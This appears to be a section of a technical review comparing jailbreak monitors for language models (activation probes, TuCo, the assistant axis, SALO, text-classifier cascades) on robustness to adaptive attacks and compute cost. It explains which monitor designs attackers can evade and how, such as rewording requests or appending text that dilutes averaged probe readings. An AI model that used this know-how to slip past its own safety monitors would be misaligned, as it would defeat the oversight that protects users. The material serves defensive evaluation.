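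The premise would hold if anything that made the model comply also necessarily changed the score. A correlation across existing attacks is weak evidence of this, because the people who made those attacks had no reason to aim for normal readings. Some existing attacks produce normal readings anyway. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, requests reworded by PAIR kept a high refusal reading even though the model answered them.

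The Gemini study shows how misleading a fixed collection of jailbreaks can be. Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on two sets of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. They made one set by applying a list of existing jailbreaks to the requests, and the other by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as a new narrative.

| Monitor | Existing jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
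|---|---|---|
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 70.48% | 47.56% |

The rolling-mean probe missed less than a third as many existing jailbreaks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but twice as many rewritten attacks. The test set had 431 rewritten attacks, so the doubling is unlikely to be due to chance. An operator who had looked only at the existing jailbreaks would have chosen the wrong monitor for rewritten attacks. One probe missed only 3.94% of the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations.

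Rewriting could have made some requests harmless, and the monitor would then be correct to let them through. The team therefore counted an attack as successful only if a separate model judged the answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training.

The attacker behind this set, which the team calls "adaptive", was fairly weak. The rewriting model had one try at each request, with no feedback from earlier tries. An earlier version gave the model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether the attempt had passed the monitor and produced a harmful answer. That version did no better than repeating the first turn independently. A skilled person might make better use of feedback, so 42% may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

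Kramár and colleagues are similarly cautious about their techniques, which they say do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite other work arguing that a significant reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve.

### The protection that token order gives

The best argument for robustness is that text added after a harmful request cannot change the activations the model has already computed for the request, because attention draws only on earlier tokens. Whether this protects a monitor depends on how it combines its readings across tokens. If it averages them, added text can dilute the signal from the request, but if it takes the maximum, added text cannot lower the result. A monitor that reads only the last token gets no protection, because that token's activations can be changed by the text the attacker adds before it.

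SALO searches a window of layers and tokens for signs of refusal and keeps the strongest response to each pattern it has learned. This does not quite guarantee protection, because SALO's last step combines these responses using learned weights, some of which may be negative. If a pattern's weight is negative, a stronger response to that pattern lowers the final score.

Hu and colleagues tested SALO on 70 harmful requests, against an attacker who had full access to Qwen2.5-7B, the detector and its threshold.

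| Outcome | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted to SALO |
|---|---|---|
| SALO detected the attempt | 98.6% | 84.3% |
| The model gave a harmful answer | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| Harmful answer that SALO missed | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The adapted attack evaded SALO more often, but in both conditions only one of the 70 requests led to an undetected harmful answer. Many of the prompts that evaded SALO no longer worked as harmful requests. In one example, the model didn't understand a request about manipulating financial markets and replied with a question about programming. The one success in the adapted condition was a request to review a product the writer had never used, which Hu and colleagues describe as a grey area. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without destroying the harmful meaning.

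The result is encouraging, but it doesn't justify that conclusion. One success in 70 is consistent with a true success rate between about 0.04% and 7.7%. At the threshold used, the monitor also flagged 10% of the harmless XSTest questions, and a threshold that flagged fewer of them would catch fewer attacks. Most importantly, the attack only added text after the request, where the token-order argument is strongest.

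An attacker can instead reword the whole request, which changes the activations from the first altered token onwards. In the Gemini results, the rolling-mean probe missed 42% of the attacks that rewrote the request, even though it also keeps its highest reading, so later text cannot lower its score. SALO might do better because it looks for signs of refusal rather than harmful content, but Hu and colleagues do not report a test in which the attacker rewords requests to evade it.

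### TuCo and the assistant axis

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an adaptive test of TuCo or the assistant axis. Nuti and colleagues used attacks that target the model's refusals, but none of these attacks were designed to keep TuCo at a normal level. Lu and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a character. They suggest that readings on the axis could serve as a real-time measure in deployed models, but leave this to future work.

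There is reason to expect both signals to be vulnerable. TuCo is computed at the last token of the prompt, so text added anywhere in the prompt can affect it. It also combines the effects of all post-training, so its value can be normal even when refusal training does not have its normal influence. For an open model with a published base version, an attacker can calculate TuCo as easily as the operator can.

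The assistant axis measures the model's response, but its reading depends mostly on the user's latest message, so the user has a lot of control over it. If the user brings the reading back to normal, the important question is whether the model's behaviour returns to normal too.

Two results from Lu and colleagues suggest that it does so only partly. In one conversation, a jailbreak moved Qwen 3 32B far from its default character, and the model consistently answered unethical requests. When the reading later returned to the normal range, the model refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. In the other half, the model presumably gave a harmful answer while the reading was normal.

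Activation capping keeps the reading in the edited layers from falling below a typical level for the default assistant. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, but more than 40% of them remained, so a normal reading on the axis is not enough to prevent harmful answers. This does not show that an attacker could find a prompt with the same effect as editing the activations.

### What human attackers achieved

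The largest tests against people trying to defeat a monitor come from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside participants for finding jailbreaks in models guarded by four successive systems, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants could query the guarded model but did not receive its weights or the monitor's. They looked for a single strategy that would work on all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

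The study counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. We calculated the intervals in the table from the published counts.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
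| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The last system has the lowest rate, but a single event gives little information about how rare such events are. If finds are independent and μ is the number expected in 198,000 attempts, the limits of the interval come from two equations:

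1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ is about 0.025

(1 + μ) × e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ is about 5.57

The chance of finding at least one vulnerability would be 2.5% at the lower value, and the chance of finding at most one would be 2.5% at the upper value. Dividing both values by 198 gives a range of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which overlaps most of the range for the oldest system.

If the newest system were as vulnerable as the oldest appeared to be, participants would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities in it on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Across the three newer systems, participants found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is better evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how the newer systems rank against each other.

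The intervals also do not account for differences between the tests. The systems guarded different Claude models. For the two cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking criteria, and moved more of the reward towards attacks that worked on every question. The attempts are not independent either. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and made about 114 attempts an hour, so many attempts were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones.

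Time may be a better guide to the work involved:

| System | Reported time to find |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 27 hours on average, for the four attacks that worked on all eight questions |
| One exchange classifier | 100 hours, for the one attack that worked on all eight |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 33 hours on average, for high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 30 hours, for the one high-risk vulnerability |

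The person who found the one success in 198,000 attempts reported spending less than a working week on it. Most of the 1,736 hours produced nothing, so someone starting out should expect to need much longer. No participant found an attack on either cascade that answered all eight questions in the required detail, but experts outside the bounty programme found such attacks on the cascade of text classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. A system may therefore have a universal jailbreak even if a bounty programme finds none.

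These results support a version of premise 4 in which evading a probe combined with a text classifier is possible but takes skill and time. They do not apply to signals of weakened safety training, because none of the four systems used such signals.

### What defenders can do

Operators can combine monitors that make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but the second monitor adds nothing if they always miss the same attacks. The probe in Anthropic's cascade was useful partly because its errors were less correlated with the text classifier's.

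Luo and Han measured the benefit of combining monitors that read text. WildGuard alone reduced attack success by an average of 79.9%, and a much smaller classifier called PromptGuard reduced it by 54.0%. If the two missed attacks independently, together they would reduce attack success by about 91%, but the measured reduction was 86.7%. The most protective combination they recommended, which used several defences before and after the model, reached 97.4%. But they chose attacks that succeeded against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may leave out attacks that target particular defences. An adaptive attacker would look for inputs that every monitor misses.

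Adding a signal of weakened safety training to a text classifier could make evasion harder, because an attacker would have to keep two quite different readings normal and still get a useful answer.

Monitoring during generation also helps. An attacker can disguise a request, but the response has to contain the harmful information in a form the attacker can use. Disguising the response also tends to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Since the drop depends on the disguise, someone may find one that reduces accuracy even less.

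Limits on repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Luo and Han found that, even with no jailbreak, Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 58% of harmful requests within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. For GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 7% to 11%, so retries help much less when a model refuses consistently. Kramár and colleagues advise against choosing randomly between thresholds in a misuse monitor, because an attacker could resubmit the same request until the monitor used a lenient one.

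Providers usually restrict attempts by acting against accounts. Luo and Han note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Several flags from one account are much better evidence than a single flag. If a harmless user has 100 exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 50,000. An attacker whom the monitor usually catches would reach three flags within a few attempts.

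Cunningham and colleagues used a similar contrast when they analysed the bounty programme. To exclude people using their access for other purposes, they counted only attempts from users with a refusal rate above 5%, which is 100 times the 0.05% rate for ordinary traffic on the newest system.

Account limits have weaknesses too. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, or practise on a substitute model and use the real service only at the end. False positives also cluster, so a chemist could collect several flags in a day of legitimate work. The assistant axis would be an especially poor basis for suspending accounts, because someone who often discusses emotional problems could collect flags as quickly as an attacker.

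## Cost compared with classifiers that read the text

A probe adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run a model, but TuCo can double it. Although both methods examine the model's internals, premise 5 (that the measurement takes less compute than having a separate model read the text, for similar protection) can hold for only one of them.

### Operations per token

Cunningham and colleagues compare the two kinds of monitor with a pair of approximations. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads, and a language model does about one of each for every parameter (the learned numbers that make up its weights):

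probe operations per token = 2 × layers read × width

language model operations per token = 2 × parameters

The width is the number of entries in each activation vector. The second formula leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For a guarded model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of width 8,192, the formulas give:

| Monitor | Calculation | Operations per token | Share of the guarded model's own work |
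|---|---|---|---|
| One direction at one layer | 2 × 8,192 | 16,000 | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe on all layers | 2 × 80 × 8,192 | 1.3 million | 0.001% |
| Output classifier with 8 billion parameters | 2 × 8 billion | 16 billion | 11% |
| Full second pass for TuCo | 2 × 70 billion | 140 billion | 100% |

The classifier needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the all-layer probe, and TuCo needs almost nine times as many as the classifier. A method that uses internal signals can therefore need more compute than one that reads the text. Probes reuse computation the model has already done, while TuCo also has to run the base model's layers.

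The refusal direction and the assistant axis belong in the first row, so they easily meet the part of premise 5 about compute. Weight Watch also takes little compute, because it needs the base model only before monitoring begins. The likelihood ratio and the divergence from a base model take as much compute as TuCo if the second model is the same size as the first.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure consistent with the first row. Its probe read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and used about a million times fewer operations than comparable language-model monitors, assuming the activations were already available from the model's normal run. Overall, the probe ranked cases about as well as models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared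 with about 55% for Llama-70B following written instructions.

### TuCo's memory requirements

TuCo also needs the base model's weights in memory. At two bytes per parameter, this adds 140 GB to the 140 GB that a 70-billion-parameter model already takes up. An 8-billion-parameter classifier adds 16 GB, and the all-layer probe's weights add 1.3 MB.

Measurements on a smaller model show a similar difference between probes and classifiers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports peak memory use of 6.5 to 7.0 GB for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with probes attached. With a separate guard model, the peak was 8.0 to 22.8 GB, depending on the guard's size.

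Taking readings during generation requires a second store of keys and values. For each token, attention computes a key, which determines how much later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which contains the information they receive. The software that runs the model stores both to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The base model needs its own store because its layers have different weights, so they produce different keys and values from the same activations.

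In Llama 3 70B, each of the 80 layers stores 2,048 of these numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a second store would take 80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. The operator would need an extra 3.3 GB for every 10,000-token conversation in progress.

### Why one reading needs less than a second pass

Nuti and colleagues put the total cost of TuCo at about two forward passes, because their procedure runs every base layer on every token of the prompt. A single reading at the last token needs much less:

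1. TuCo adds up components at the last token only, so the software needs each base layer's output only at that position.
2. To compute that output, attention needs the base model's keys and values at every position. The rest of the layer then works on the last position alone.
3. In an ordinary run, the software would also need each layer's full output at the earlier positions, because the next layer computes its keys and values from them. In TuCo, the next base layer takes its input from the fine-tuned model's run, which already has the activations for every position.
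4. At earlier positions, the software therefore needs only the base model's keys and values.

For a prompt of n tokens:

cost of one reading ≈ (n − 1) × cost of keys and values for one token + cost of a full pass for one token

In Llama 3 70B, the weights that produce keys and values number 80 × 2 × 8,192 × 1,024, or about 1.3 billion, which is 2% of the model. Using them takes about 2.7 billion operations per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one reading would take 999 × 2.7 billion + 140 billion, or about 2.8 trillion operations, compared with 140 trillion for a full second pass.

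An 8-billion-parameter text classifier needs 16 trillion operations to read the same prompt. One TuCo reading could then take less than a fifth of that compute, though still about 2,000 times as much as the all-layer probe.

How much compute the shortcut saves depends on the model's design. Llama 3 70B needs few weights for keys and values because groups of attention heads share the same keys and values. Llama 2 7B has no such sharing, so these weights make up about a sixth of each layer, and one reading would take about a sixth of the compute of a second pass. The shortcut doesn't reduce the memory required, because the last token still has to go through every base layer in full.

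During generation, every new token is the last token when the model produces it, so a reading at each one takes the full 140 billion operations. Taking a reading only at every sixteenth token would reduce the average to about 11 billion operations per token, since the tokens in between need only keys and values. That is less than the classifier's 16 billion, but the monitor could detect the start of a harmful passage up to 15 tokens late.

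### Measured costs at Anthropic

Text classifiers were expensive when Anthropic first used them against jailbreaks. The original Constitutional Classifiers added about 23% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four later systems with one another:

| System | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 |
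| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 |

These figures are percentages of the cost of the first system in the table, not of the guarded model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the last system, listed at 3.5%, would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4 on its traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run, because the classifier's cost would stay the same.

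A simple formula explains most of the difference between the two cascades:

cost of a cascade = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. With the probe as the first stage, that stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the fall from 27.8 to 3.5.

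Probes account for only part of the reduction from 150 to 3.5. Changing to a newer second-stage classifier with a more efficient pipeline gave a threefold reduction. Adding a text classifier as a first stage then nearly halved the remaining figure, and replacing that classifier with a probe reduced it by a further factor of eight.

The saving also depends on the traffic. On recorded attacks and other test exchanges about weapons, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe cascade could stop more attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone at one-hundredth of the cost. In the live trial, the saving was about 18-fold compared with running the second-stage classifier on all traffic.

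#### Between a probe and a separate model

An operator can also reuse most of the guarded model and retrain only a small part. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this on requests for help with biological weapons. They copied the last layer of a Claude 3 model and retrained the copy as a classifier. The model still used the original layer to generate responses, so the retraining could not affect them.

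| Monitor | Extra compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe read after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the running-average probe |
| Retrained copy of the last layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The percentages for the running-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the true values depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential. The prompts the team used came from attackers trying to defeat other classifiers, so detection could be worse against someone targeting these monitors. Even so, the retrained layer is a good option for an operator who wants better detection than a linear probe provides but lacks the compute to run a separate model.

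### Measured costs elsewhere

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, and that their cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

The second figure is approximate. Nearly all of a cascade's cost comes from the prompts it sends to Flash, so a cost of one-fiftieth implies that it sends about 2% of prompts, if those prompts are of average length. For the cascade with the lowest error, the paper gives this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving would still be large at those rates, about 12-fold or 33-fold.

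Operation counts can understate how long a probe takes to run, because starting even a tiny calculation takes time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) timed a probe that reads every layer of Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether an agent needs a tool. One reading added 0.69 milliseconds. On a model with about a fifth as many activations to read, it still added 0.35 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters for a single reading after the prompt, which takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to process. Generating each token typically takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, so repeating the reading at every token would add between 1% and 14% to that time.

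Better engineering can avoid most of this delay. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe built into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running open models. The probe scores each token as the model generates it and adds less than 0.5% overhead to serving. Its best version averaged an F1 of 0.873 over eight test sets of responses, compared with 0.860 for the best separate classifier tested. The test sets were fixed and did not include attacks designed to defeat the probe, but the result supports both halves of premise 5 for probes that recognise harmful content. No comparable result exists for a signal of weakened safety training.

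### Training and maintenance

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the operator has to train a new one for each model. Ant Group's team adapted SingProbe separately to 29 open models. Smaller changes to the setup may not require retraining. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes trained on prompt activations at one batch size and numerical precision also worked at a different batch size and precision.

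Fitting the probe's weights takes little compute, but the operator first has to run every training example through the guarded model. Storing the resulting activations can take a lot of space. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 GB, and those for all 80 layers take up 1.3 TB.

Kramár and colleagues saved activations from a single layer to disk to try many probe designs quickly. They note that Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe reads many layers, instead recommend regenerating activations during training. Including long prompts raised the training cost 22-fold, even with a custom data-loading system. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best version, so the increase would have applied to all 100 runs.

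Labelling new examples can be a better use of resources than building a larger probe. McKenzie and colleagues raised their probe's average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples of the kind of text it would monitor, and to more than 0.97 by adding 256.

TuCo requires no training, but an operator still has to choose and test a threshold for each model. For any monitor that has to withstand attack, this may take more work than training. The bounty programme for Anthropic's probe cascade, for example, took far more hours than fitting a linear probe would.

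### Access and engineering

Only a model's provider or someone running open weights can read its activations. A business that buys access through an API therefore cannot use a probe, the assistant axis or TuCo unless the provider offers these measurements as a service. TuCo also requires the matching base model, which developers of open models do not always release.

The provider then has to change the software that runs the model. It must copy activations without slowing generation, keep each user's scores separate when it processes many conversations together, and stop a response when a score crosses the threshold. Copying can add little delay. Gao found that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay for a single input and 0.067% for a batch of eight, not including the time to run a probe on the captured activations.

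Adding probes to a production system takes considerable work. Kramár and colleagues name 15 people who worked on doing this at Google. TuCo would require deeper changes to the software, which would have to pass activations from each fine-tuned layer to the corresponding base layer. If the base model ran on separate machines, the example model would have to send them about 1.3 GB of activations for every 1,000 tokens.

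### Delay and human review

A probe can produce its score almost as soon as the model computes the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a separate response classifier adds a delay of at least one forward pass. A prompt classifier doesn't have to delay the first token, because it can run in parallel with the guarded model and is usually smaller. In a cascade, only the escalated exchanges wait for the second stage.

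The delay from TuCo would depend on how the operator ran it. A full second pass over the prompt on the same chips could double the time before the first token. The last-token reading would add less delay, but the base model's weights would still take up memory that could otherwise hold other users' conversations.

Reviewing false flags can take people longer than any of these calculations would take a chip. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, on chips that sustain 200 trillion operations per second. On one chip, the all-layer probe would take about 7 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter classifier 22 hours, and a full second pass for TuCo 194 hours. If 1% of exchanges were falsely flagged, people would need 300 hours or more to review them at two minutes each.

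A monitor that saves compute but flags more harmless exchanges could cost more overall once human review and blocked actions are counted. Gao did not measure these costs and so makes no claim about whether the tested monitors would be worth deploying. Most comparisons of probes and classifiers also omit the cost of acting on a flag, though they report compute and error rates.

### The case for separate classifiers

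A separate classifier needs only text, so the same one can guard several models, including those the operator can reach only through an API. The classifier still works when a provider replaces the guarded model, although the operator should check that it handles the new model's writing style. The operator can also update the classifier after a new attack without changing the guarded model or waiting for its next version.

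Training the guarded model to classify its own exchanges would remove the need for a second model, but the classifier would no longer be independent of the model it guards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that such training could affect the model's other behaviour, make problems harder to patch, and complicate an already complex training process.

Some text classifiers can follow a new policy without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written policy and a text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and give a verdict. The written reasoning can help a reviewer understand why the model flagged a text, whereas a low TuCo or a high probe score comes with no explanation.

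This flexibility takes a lot of compute. OpenAI reports that a similar internal tool has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. To reduce this, the company uses small classifiers to choose what the tool reads. It also sometimes runs the tool in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than one that reasons from a policy.

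For operators who can use either approach, the 140 GB that TuCo needs for the base version of a 70-billion-parameter model could instead hold eight separate 8-billion-parameter classifiers. No published test shows that TuCo would catch enough of the jailbreaks that both a probe and one such classifier miss to justify the memory it uses.
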